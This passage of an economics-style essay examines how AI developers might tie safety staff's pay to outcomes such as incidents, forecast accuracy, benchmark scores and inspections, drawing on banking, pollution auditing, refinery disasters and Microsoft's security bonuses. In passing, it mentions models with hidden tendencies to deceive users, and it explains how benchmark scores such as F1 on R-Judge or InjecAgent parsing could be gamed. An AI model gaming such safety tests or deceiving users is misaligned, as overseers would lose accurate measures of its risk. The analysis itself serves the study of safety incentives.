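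How long a developer should hold back a bonus therefore depends on how long it takes to discover careless work. If attackers find nearly all the weaknesses in a filter within its first year, the developer learns little by holding the bonus for another nine years. A model's hidden tendency to deceive its users might take much longer to discover.

Banking regulators have made deferral compulsory for some staff, and a government could do the same for AI developers. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) shows how such a rule can lead managers to take less care. The regulator sets the minimum wait, but the bank still decides how much of a manager's pay depends on managing risk well. A very long wait makes that kind of pay so expensive that the bank offers less of it. Using the table's figures, a developer that values the engineer's care at $3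 million would offer the ten-year bonus, but would drop it if a law required a 20-year wait, because the bonus would then cost $3.7 million.

They find that a moderate requirement to delay pay reliably increases care only if the manager has good offers elsewhere. The bank must pay such a manager well anyway, and once the law requires a delay, it costs the bank little to make the payment depend on what happens in the meantime. AI researchers have good offers, so a short compulsory delay might work better at a developer than in an industry where staff have few alternatives. The theory is about banks, though, and nobody has tested it on AI staff.

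Instead of paying a separate $3.4 million bonus, a developer could attach the same condition to equity it already grants. By IBTimes UK's figures, Anthropic's unvested options alone averaged about $9 million per employee in mid-2026, though they are surely spread very unevenly. A developer could let the last $3.4 million of an engineer's grant vest only if three years passed without a serious incident. The engineer would still gain from a fast launch through the shares, so the condition would have to outweigh that gain as well.

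Teamwork is a bigger difficulty. Suppose 20 engineers together cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, each contributing a twentieth of the reduction. If one of them stops taking care, the risk rises only from 1% to 1.05%, which raises the chance of forfeiture over three years by about 0.15 percentage points. Each engineer would then need a bonus of $68 million. Deferred pay is therefore much better suited to a manager whose decisions affect the whole risk than to an engineer who owns one part of a filter.

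It also works better for common accidents than for catastrophes. If care cuts the yearly risk from 0.02% to 0.01%, the three-year bonus rises to about $333 million, even for a single engineer responsible for the whole reduction. A catastrophe might also bankrupt the developer, and then careful and careless staff would both lose their deferred pay.

With clawback, the developer doesn't have to pay staff extra for waiting, because they get the money at once. But it then has to recover the money from people who have paid tax on it, spent it or moved abroad. If it recovers the money only half the time, the $3.4 million bonus has to double. A rival can undo either arrangement by hiring the engineer and replacing the lost money.

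Staff who lose pay when an incident occurs also have a reason to overlook incidents. The engineers who built a filter are often best placed to detect that users have got past it. They might classify a successful attack as a test, or rate its severity just below the level that cancels the bonus. To prevent this, the developer needs someone without a deferred bonus to look for incidents and rate them. It also has to adjust for the number of users, since a model with 500 million users will have more incidents than one with 5,000, even if its protections are better.

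### Pay for accurate forecasts

Forecasts give the developer something to measure before any harm occurs. An evaluator could estimate the probability that a model will cause a serious incident within a year of release, and the developer could base pay on how accurate these estimates turn out to be. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this kind of accuracy score for weather forecasts.

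Suppose the evaluator believes the risk is *p* and reports *q*. The developer deducts *b · (1 − q)²* if the incident happens and *b · q²* if it doesn't, where *b* sets the size of the penalty. The evaluator expects to lose:

*b · [p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q²] = b · [(q − p)² + p · (1 − p)]*

The evaluator cannot change the last term, *p · (1 − p)*, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. Economists call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

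The rule stops working as soon as the evaluator gains something from a low number. If each unit of lower reported risk is worth *k* to the evaluator, a report of *q* costs *k · q* on top of the expected penalty. The total is lowest when *2b · (q − p) + k = 0*, which gives:

*q = p − k/(2b)*

If the formula gives a negative number, the evaluator reports zero. In the earlier example, a warning cost an evaluator $150,000 in share value. If a reported risk of 10% has that effect, and the loss grows in proportion to the reported risk, *k* is $1.5 million. Keeping the report within one percentage point of the evaluator's belief would then require a *b* of $75 million, and an evaluator who reported almost no risk before a disaster would owe nearly $75 million. With *b* at $1 million, the formula subtracts 75 percentage points, so an evaluator who believes the risk is 75% or lower reports zero.

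An evaluator paid in cash might have a *k* close to zero, in which case even a small penalty makes honest reporting the best choice. Scoring therefore cannot replace cash pay, but it may supplement it. If an evaluator fears blame for a missed danger, they gain from reporting a high number, so *k* is negative and the formula predicts a report above *p*.

A contract that rewards honest reporting can still give an evaluator little reason to investigate carefully. With *b* at $1 million, an evaluator who reports 1% when the true risk is 2% loses only $100 on average, because the formula squares the error. That is too little to justify a week of extra work in the evenings. If the disaster would cause $100 billion in harm, however, the same error understates the expected harm by $1 billion. A score based on the logarithm of the reported probability penalizes errors about rare events more. If both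 rules charge about $980,000 for a report of 1% followed by a disaster, the same error costs about $830 on average under the logarithmic rule. But the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so an evaluator who reported zero before a disaster would owe an infinite amount.

Forecasts of rare events also can't be scored when they stop a release, and these are the most important forecasts. The evaluator predicts what will happen if the developer releases the model, so if executives believe the prediction and cancel, nobody finds out whether it was right.

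Evaluators can take advantage of this. Suppose the developer cancels any release with a reported risk of 5% or more, and *b* is $1 million. An evaluator who believes the risk is 4% expects a penalty of $38,400, but can avoid it by reporting 5%, which stops the release. If the developer instead pays $100,000 minus the penalty, but only when it releases the model, evaluators are tempted to understate the risk. An evaluator who believes the risk is 6% gets nothing for reporting 6%, but expects $43,500 for reporting just under 5%.

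The developer can remove both temptations by paying a fixed amount when a forecast stops the release. This amount should equal what an honest evaluator would expect to earn at the cutoff, which here is $100,000 minus $47,500, or $52,500. An evaluator who puts the probability at 4% then prefers to report 4%, and one who puts it at 6% prefers to stop the release. The fixed amount resembles the payment for a warning in Levitt and Snyder's contract and has the same weakness, because an evaluator who ran no tests can report 10% and collect $52,500. Executives also can't tell a true 6% from a true 60%, because both forecasts earn the same amount and stop the release, which leaves no outcome to check them against.

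Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem as decision markets. Robin Hanson (1999) proposed letting people bet on what would follow from each option a company is considering. For a company deciding whether to release a model, one market would predict the chance of an incident if it releases, and another the chance if it waits. The company reads the prices, chooses, and returns all the stakes in the market for the option it rejected. A trader who discovers a serious danger and bets on it may stop the release, and then gets the stake back with no profit. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) showed that traders can gain by misleading the company if it always picks the option with the best forecast.

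Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, found a way to keep forecasters honest. The company must give every option at least a small chance of being chosen, and when it chooses an unlikely option, it must multiply the forecasters' scores to make up for the rarity of that choice. If a developer released one in a hundred of the models that forecasters had warned about, it would multiply the scores for those releases by 100, so a penalty weight of $1 million would become $100 million.

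Overriding a recommendation at random is reasonable when choosing between two advertisements, but not when deciding whether to release a model that may cause a catastrophe. If the model has a 10% risk of causing $100 billion in harm, a 1% chance of releasing it despite a warning adds $100 million in expected harm for each warning. Executives would also have to release a model that their own evaluators had told them not to release.

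A safer approach is to score evaluators' forecasts on questions that will be answered whether or not the release goes ahead. An evaluator might predict whether a second team will break a filter within 40 hours, or whether a model will complete a practice attack once testers give it better tools. Scoring fifty such forecasts a year would also reduce the role of luck. Evaluators must not be able to influence the answers. An evaluator who predicted that the filter would hold could, for example, give the second team poor advice. Skill at predicting next month's test results also may not carry over to a danger that no test covers.

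### Pay for test scores

The simplest safety result to write into a contract is a benchmark score, the share of a standard set of tasks that a model handles safely. Everyone can see the score soon after training, without waiting for a disaster. Under the multitask model, staff would concentrate on whatever raises the score, so the contract's effect on safety depends on how well the benchmark measures it.

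In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many benchmarks that developers counted as safety tests largely measured general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined about a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the direction in which models differ most. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

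MT-Bench, which tests whether a chatbot gives answers people would like, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these measures of "alignment" were about as closely correlated with capability as capability tests are with each other. The amount of computing power used in training predicted the MT-Bench ranking about as well as capability did, at 79.8%.

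A safety team with a bonus based on MT-Bench would therefore earn the bonus whenever the company trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* when developers present such progress as progress in safety. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, but caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A developer could pay only for the part of a score that capability does not predict. The team would then no longer be rewarded for general capability gains, but the remaining part of the score is smaller and depends more on luck, so the bonus should depend on it less strongly.

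Newer benchmarks test AI agents, which use tools and take actions, but they bring problems of their own. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe records it catches. If *π* is the share of records that really are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of *π* and a recall of 1, so:

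*F1 = 2π/(1 + π)*

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. A team paid by F1 could therefore outscore several real models by training its own to label everything unsafe. Averaging the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records would fix this particular flaw, because that model would then score only 0.5.

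No formula resolves the disagreement between benchmarks. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on these two benchmarks and a third, R-Judge. The table shows the highest-scoring model on each, and one that did badly on AgentHarm. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer.

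| Model | R-Judge, harmless records cleared | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The Llama-3.1-8B team would have earned the largest bonus under AgentHarm and almost the smallest under InjecAgent. The benchmarks measure different behavior, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a manager who picks the benchmark after seeing the results can justify almost any bonus.

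Staff could also exploit the scoring rules. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, and its main score ignores whether the agent refused. A model that tries to help a criminal and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and co-authors scored models on InjecAgent using only the answers that the program could read, which for some models were as few as 38.7% of the total. A team could improve such a score by making its model produce unreadable output whenever it would otherwise fail.

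They ran each model only once on each benchmark and describe all their analyses as exploratory. In their first seven models, those that did well at clearing harmless records seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. They had to give up that finding when the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. A company that tuned its bonuses to a pattern in its last seven models could make the same mistake. Newer models may also rank differently, but the flaw in F1 is arithmetic, so it applies to any model.

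### Pay for completed procedures

A developer can instead pay staff for completing assigned tasks, such as trying 200 attacks on a filter or having a colleague review every change. This protects staff from bad luck, since a careful evaluator who finds nothing still gets paid. But the developer then has to check that they did the work, and checking everything would take almost as long as doing it again.

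Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, work out how far random checks can help. They have companies and regulators in mind, but the same reasoning applies to an engineer and an employer. The engineer can take a costly safety step or skip it. An engineer who skips it may get caught by an inspection or by an accident, and loses the whole payment in either case. Taking the step pays if:

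*P · [1 − (1 − i) · (1 − h)] ≥ c*

*P* is the payment, *i* is the chance of an inspection, *h* is the chance that skipping the step causes an accident, and *c* is the cost of the step. If the step costs $100,000 worth of effort and *h* is 1%, the payment has to be at least:

| Chance of inspection | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| 10% | $917,000 |
| 25% | $388,000 |
| 50% | $198,000 |

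Checking one piece of work in ten cuts the payment by more than 90%. Fallah and Jordan prove that without inspections, a contract that gives the engineer a share of the project's revenue may fail no matter how large the share is. If the project brings in at most $5 million on average and the chance of an accident is below 2%, even receiving all the revenue would not make a $100,000 safety step worthwhile for the engineer.

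In their model, when inspections become more expensive, the employer inspects less and pays more. When the safety step itself becomes more expensive, the employer also pays more, but may inspect more or less often, because staff with more pay to lose need less watching. An employer with a limited number of inspectors may send them all to the staff who are cheapest to check and ignore the rest. Staff who don't want to be inspected therefore have a reason to make their work hard to check, for example by keeping poor records. Automatically recording every test would counter this by making inspection cheap.

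The model assumes that an inspector always finds out whether someone took the safety step. That is plausible for a code review but much less so for a search for hidden abilities. An evaluator could run all 200 required attacks as small variations on one idea, and the procedure would still look complete in the records. To catch this, the developer would need a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests independently and see whether new problems turn up. This measures quality as well as compliance, and repeating only a sample keeps it affordable.

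Procedures also go out of date. A checklist written for a model that answers questions may leave out the most dangerous things an agent with internet access can do, and staff paid to complete the list earn nothing extra for going beyond it.

### What the pay filings show

Financial Express's account of Anthropic's prospectus describes a good deal of conditional pay, but no safety conditions. A clawback policy lets the company recover pay if it has to correct its published accounts. American exchanges have required listed companies to have such a policy since 2023. A dangerous release would not trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong.

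Anthropic still has some of the arrangements that a safety condition on pay would need. It bans executives from hedging their shares (buying protection against a fall in price). Without that ban, an executive could insure against the potential loss that makes a deferred bonus work as an incentive. After the offering, a board committee oversees executive pay, and another Financial Express article identifies its chair as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules, which let controlled companies operate without an independent pay committee.

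The committee would need very large sums to change a founder's incentives. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. Suppose that hurrying a release would add a dollar to the share price, worth about $240 million to each founder, but would also raise the yearly risk of a serious incident from 1% to 2%. A three-year forfeiture rule would outweigh that gain only if it put $8.2 billion of each founder's shares at risk, about two fifths of the stake. The shares would fall after an incident anyway, which would reduce the amount needed.

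The severance terms may encourage caution more than they seem to. If the board dismisses Dario or Daniela Amodei without cause, that executive gets 24 months' salary, about $2.8 million at current rates, and another 12 months of vesting. An executive fired for refusing to launch a model would therefore keep part of the pay at stake, provided the dismissal counted as without cause. No comparable terms are publicly known for Anthropic's risk evaluators, who may need the protection more.

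Microsoft has tied part of its senior executives' pay to cybersecurity, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it bases its risk evaluators' pay on confirmed flaws, later incidents, forecast accuracy or test scores. If one does, its stock-market filings are unlikely to show it, because American rules require companies to itemize pay only for directors and a few top executives.

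## Evidence from auditing, banking, industrial safety and cybersecurity

Since no frontier developer is known to pay safety staff for safety results, the evidence on such contracts comes from other industries. Researchers have randomly assigned pollution auditors and loan officers to different contracts. Studies of bank risk managers only compare banks that chose their own arrangements. The evidence from refineries, oil rigs and software is mostly case histories, which can show how a pay scheme went wrong but not how often such schemes fail.

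### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

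The existing system had rules against cheating. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

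The experiment covered 473 plants. A lottery put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
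- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check their readings. The table shows the results for particles in boiler smoke. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

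| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Rechecks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, but the rechecks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-system readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

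The improvement cannot be due to better auditors joining the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and firms that did so reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This also makes it unlikely that the higher fees helped just by giving firms more money, because a richer firm could have done better work at all its plants.

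The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got every part, although accuracy pay began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at the new-system plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. There was no such jump at the old-system plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more truthful, but the comparison is between two years rather than two randomly chosen groups, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the jump.

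Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without rechecks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Rechecks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the new-system plants than at the old-system plants. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

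More honest reports led only the worst polluters to clean up, because the regulator was likely to act only against them. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Similarly, an accurate report from a risk evaluator will change a release only if executives are prepared to delay it.

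A risk evaluator at an AI developer is in much the same position as an auditor under the old system, since the developer selects, pays and can replace its evaluators. The developer could copy part of the reform internally by assigning evaluators to models at random, paying them from a budget that no product manager controls, and having a second team redo a fifth of their tests. It would also have to give them enough time, because evaluators can't properly do a three-week test in three days, just as Gujarat's auditors couldn't do a proper audit for 24,000 rupees.

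Rechecks are less informative in AI testing than in pollution auditing. An engineer who measures the same chimney gets a number to compare with the auditor's. An evaluator who honestly reports that a model showed no dangerous skill may still be wrong, and a second team that finds nothing may have overlooked the same method of eliciting the skill. The rechecks also did not address audits that never took place. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no report in each year, and the new system did not significantly change that share.

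The formula for accuracy pay averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the rechecks, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel one that was too low for another. A developer should avoid this weakness, because an evaluator who exaggerated a minor danger and understated a serious one could look perfectly accurate.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and recheckers might eventually collude. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

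### Loan officers who pay for bad decisions

A loan officer reads an applicant's file, estimates the risk and decides whether to approve the loan, a task similar to judging an AI model before release. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited 206 experienced loan officers from Indian banks and paid them to judge real applications from small businesses. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers, unlike the officers, knew which borrowers had repaid.

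Each session included six files: four loans that had been repaid, one that had defaulted and one application the lender had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of several contracts. Under the baseline contract, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 for declining. An officer who cared only about the money would approve any loan that was more likely than not to be repaid. A second contract paid for every approval, whether or not the loan was repaid. A third rewarded repaid loans but deducted 100 rupees for each default.

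Officers approved 71% of applications under the baseline contract. Paying officers for every approval raised this by about eight percentage points and reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the typical loan size. The contract with penalties made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later went bad. Total approvals fell only slightly, and profit per loan rose by roughly 3% of the typical loan size. The officers therefore became better at telling good loans from bad, not just more cautious.

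Officers did this partly by reading more of each file. Each file had about ten sections, and officers looked at five on average. The penalties raised that average by 0.4 sections. In some sessions officers had to pay three rupees for most sections, and in those sessions the penalties led them to read about one more section, compared with an average of four.

The experiment also tested whether the way officers were paid affected how they scored each applicant's credit risk, even though they knew the score had no effect on their earnings. Officers paid for every approval still rated the same applicants as less risky, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether these officers found fewer problems because they looked less carefully, adjusted the scores to justify their approvals, or came to believe that the loans were safe.

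A bank that relied on these scores might therefore think that its approval bonus had produced a safer set of loans when it had produced a worse one. An AI developer faces the same danger if its evaluators gain from launches. Their risk assessments could be too favorable even if the bonus formula does not include those assessments.

#### What happened when pay came later

In some sessions, the officers received their pay 90 days later. When officers had to pay to read sections of a file, the contract with penalties and immediate pay led them to read 1.2 more sections than under the baseline. Delaying the pay removed this extra effort, and they read about half a section fewer than under the baseline with immediate pay. The delay's effect on the quality of approved loans was less clear.

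This result shows only the disadvantage of deferring pay. The outcomes were already on record, so waiting revealed nothing new about the officers' work. The experiment therefore can't show whether several years of information about a safety filter would make up for the lost effort.

The researchers also tested an arrangement similar to a clawback, in which officers began a session with 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. Officers seemed to read slightly more, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The sum was about an hour and a half's wages for a typical participant, so the result is weak evidence of how an executive who could forfeit millions would behave.

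Differences between the officers were larger than the effect of most contracts. An officer at the 75th percentile of diligence read about 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while the penalties increased reading by only about 8% when reading was free. Optimistic or risk-averse officers responded to pay much as the others did. This suggests that, for a developer, choosing careful evaluators may matter at least as much as designing their bonuses.

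The sessions were short and the sums were small. The officers also had only one task, so the experiment leaves out the competition between product and safety work that makes many bonuses harmful. Bad loans are also common and show up quickly. More than 90% of the defaults in these files happened within five months of the loan.

#### A bank that paid for volume

Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied what happened when a large American bank introduced such bonuses in its ordinary business. Until 2005 its small-business loan officers earned a fixed salary. The bank then moved about half of the officers in its New England division to 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score came from the amount they lent, a quarter from the number of loans and a quarter from how quickly they decided.

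An earlier merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and it put the officers in one of them on the new contract. The two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans in the year before, so the comparison is fairly convincing, though weaker than a randomized trial.

Managers had hoped that the bonus would bring in new customers, but the number of applications did not increase. Loan officers instead approved more of the applications they already had. They made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%.

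The additional bad loans looked no riskier on paper. Applicants' credit scores and other recorded details had not worsened, and neither had the officers' own risk ratings. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were ignoring "soft" information, such as doubts raised by an interview that are hard to enter on a form. Because Agarwal and Ben-David could not observe these doubts, they inferred them from defaults that the recorded details did not predict.

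OpenAI's expert testers had soft information of this kind in April 2025, when some of them thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off even though its quantitative results looked good. OpenAI is not known to have paid a bonus for volume, but the bank's experience suggests that such a bonus would make these doubts even easier to set aside.

The bank had tried to prevent careless approvals by making an officer ineligible for a bonus if reviewers found unsatisfactory work in more than 5% of that officer's approved loans. Defaults rose anyway, perhaps because reviewers could not see doubts that officers had left out of a tidy file. A developer that checks only whether its evaluators have completed their paperwork could also miss doubts they did not record.

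### The pay and standing of bank risk managers

Banks also employ people to restrain the lenders and traders. This work is closer to a risk evaluator's, but researchers have found it much harder to study because no bank has set its chief risk officer's power at random.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depends partly on whether a bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is among its best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

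This pattern could arise even if risk managers had no effect, because a cautious board may both appoint a strong risk manager and avoid risky loans. In an earlier version covering the 74 largest listed banks, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) still found the pattern after comparing each bank with itself over time and controlling for its size, profits and chief executive's incentives. That rules out explanations based on permanent differences between banks, but not a change in a board's attitude that affects both risk management and lending.

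Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Regulation and Securitization*, reported a similar pattern among mortgage lenders. They measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the top five executives' pay. Where that share was larger, fewer of the lender's mortgages defaulted. High pay may attract better risk managers or give them more authority, but it may also just reflect that a company already takes risk seriously.

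The two studies compare risk managers' pay with that of other executives, so they do not show that a bonus for finding risks works. If anything, they are a reason not to cut evaluators' pay sharply to make them independent, since colleagues may take low pay as a sign of low rank.

#### The rule for control staff

Article 92 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive requires staff in bank control functions, such as risk management and compliance, to be independent of the business units they oversee and to have appropriate authority. Banks must pay them for meeting the objectives of their own function, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". Under European Banking Authority guidelines, most of their pay should also be fixed. American regulators included a principle similar to Article 92's in their 2010 guidance on bonuses, which is not legally binding.

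Under this rule, a trading desk's profits cannot determine the bonus of the person who checks its risks. The rule still allows control staff to own a stake in the bank. Article 94 of the same directive generally requires at least half of the bonuses of senior staff and major risk takers to consist of shares or similar instruments. These staff include the heads of control functions, so a chief risk officer's bonus can depend on the value of the whole bank.

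That distinction works less well at an AI developer that earns most of its money from one family of models, because an evaluator who delays the next model affects far more of the company's value than a risk manager who blocks one desk's trades. The wording of the bank rule would still allow the evaluator to hold shares, but paying the evaluator in cash would better serve the rule's purpose of keeping checkers from profiting from what they check.

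The rule also lacks direct experimental support. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from the Indian loan officers, whose risk scores improved when they earned money for approving loans.

### Injury rates that hid the risk of disaster

Industrial companies have tied pay to safety results for decades, often measured by injury counts. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

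BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker. In its 2007 report, the panel distinguished personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means containing dangerous chemicals. BP had tracked injury rates and wrongly taken their improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

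The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found the same mistake in the refinery's pay arrangements. The performance contract of the site's top manager gave the most weight to financial results. Its safety measures covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. The board also found that the same equipment had released flammable vapor several times in the previous decade, but a release that hurts nobody does not raise the injury rate.

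Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, is an even clearer example. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Managers from BP and Transocean were on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

A year later, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our company's history". Safety counted for a quarter of its executives' annual bonus, and the company paid them about two thirds of the target amount for that part. After a public outcry, the executives gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

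The usual formula for the injury rate explains how this could happen:

*rate = 200,000 · N/hours worked*

Here *N* is the number of recordable injuries, and 200,000 hours is about a year's work for 100 people. Suppose a company's 20,000 employees each work 2,000 hours a year. With 160 injuries, its rate is 0.80. If the next year brings 140 minor injuries and an explosion that kills 11 people, *N* is 151 and the rate falls to about 0.76. The executives receive a bonus for improvement despite the deaths, because a death and a broken finger each add one to *N*.

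A company could prevent this by canceling the safety bonus after any death, but it still wouldn't know whether another disaster was becoming more likely. The Baker panel recommended separate measures for process safety that cover early warnings as well as past accidents. Early warnings might include overdue inspections, broken alarms and small leaks.

Evidence that bonuses also suppress injury reports is only suggestive. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999) surveyed 98 workers doing repetitive industrial jobs. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although more than 85% had symptoms they linked to their work and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Workers mentioned fear of reprisal, and the researchers found that managers' wish for zero reported injuries had created obstacles to reporting. The study shows that official counts can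 be far too low, but it did not compare workers with and without bonuses.

A 2012 review by the US Government Accountability Office found little research on whether safety incentive programs discourage workers from reporting injuries. Experts the office consulted thought programs that reward low injury rates might do so, and were less worried about programs that reward safe behavior, such as attending training or pointing out a hazard. The suspicion is reasonable, because a whole team may lose its prize if one worker reports a sprained wrist. But nobody seems to have measured the effect as carefully as Duflo and colleagues measured false pollution reports.

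An AI developer that rewarded staff for a low rate of offensive or incorrect answers would repeat BP's mistake. Such answers are frequent and easy to count, and reducing them is worthwhile, but their rate is almost no guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The AI equivalent of a small leak might be a model that gets past a restriction during testing without doing damage. The developer should reward staff for reporting such events and judge the underlying risk separately.

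### Microsoft's security bonuses

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards its security goals. The following month its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of each leader's bonus. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

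This third applies to only a small portion of total pay. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), half of the top executives' cash bonus depends on growth and profit goals, and half on operational performance in three categories. For the chief executive, Satya Nadella, the operational part is 30%. If security still determines a third of the operational part, it accounts for about 17% of the other executives' cash bonuses and 10% of Nadella's.

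Stock makes up at least 70% of each top Microsoft executive's target pay, so salary and cash bonus together make up no more than 30%. On the same assumption, security determines at most 3% of Nadella's target pay and at most 5% of the other executives'. Some of the stock also pays out more when Microsoft's shares strongly outperform the rest of the market. An executive who had to choose between a security milestone and a profitable product would still stand to earn much more from the product, unless a breach was likely to hurt the share price.

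The company's directors also assess the operational part themselves. They can consider things a formula would miss, but they are judging executives they work with, often on evidence those executives supply. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists the next shareholders' meeting for 8 December 2026, and the pay statement for that meeting may set different weights.

A larger reduction came from outside the formula, when Nadella asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, but his total pay rose to about $79 million, mostly in stock. The cut was about 6% of the total pay he would otherwise have received. It also depended on his own request, which a board cannot count on every chief executive to make.

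There is little evidence on whether the bonuses have improved security. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) claims "significant progress" in its Secure Future Initiative, the company-wide program that includes the bonuses, but this is weak evidence because Microsoft is assessing its own program. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after an initial repair had not fully fixed them. These breaches do not prove the bonuses useless, because software flaws can be many years old and even a much safer company would suffer some attacks.

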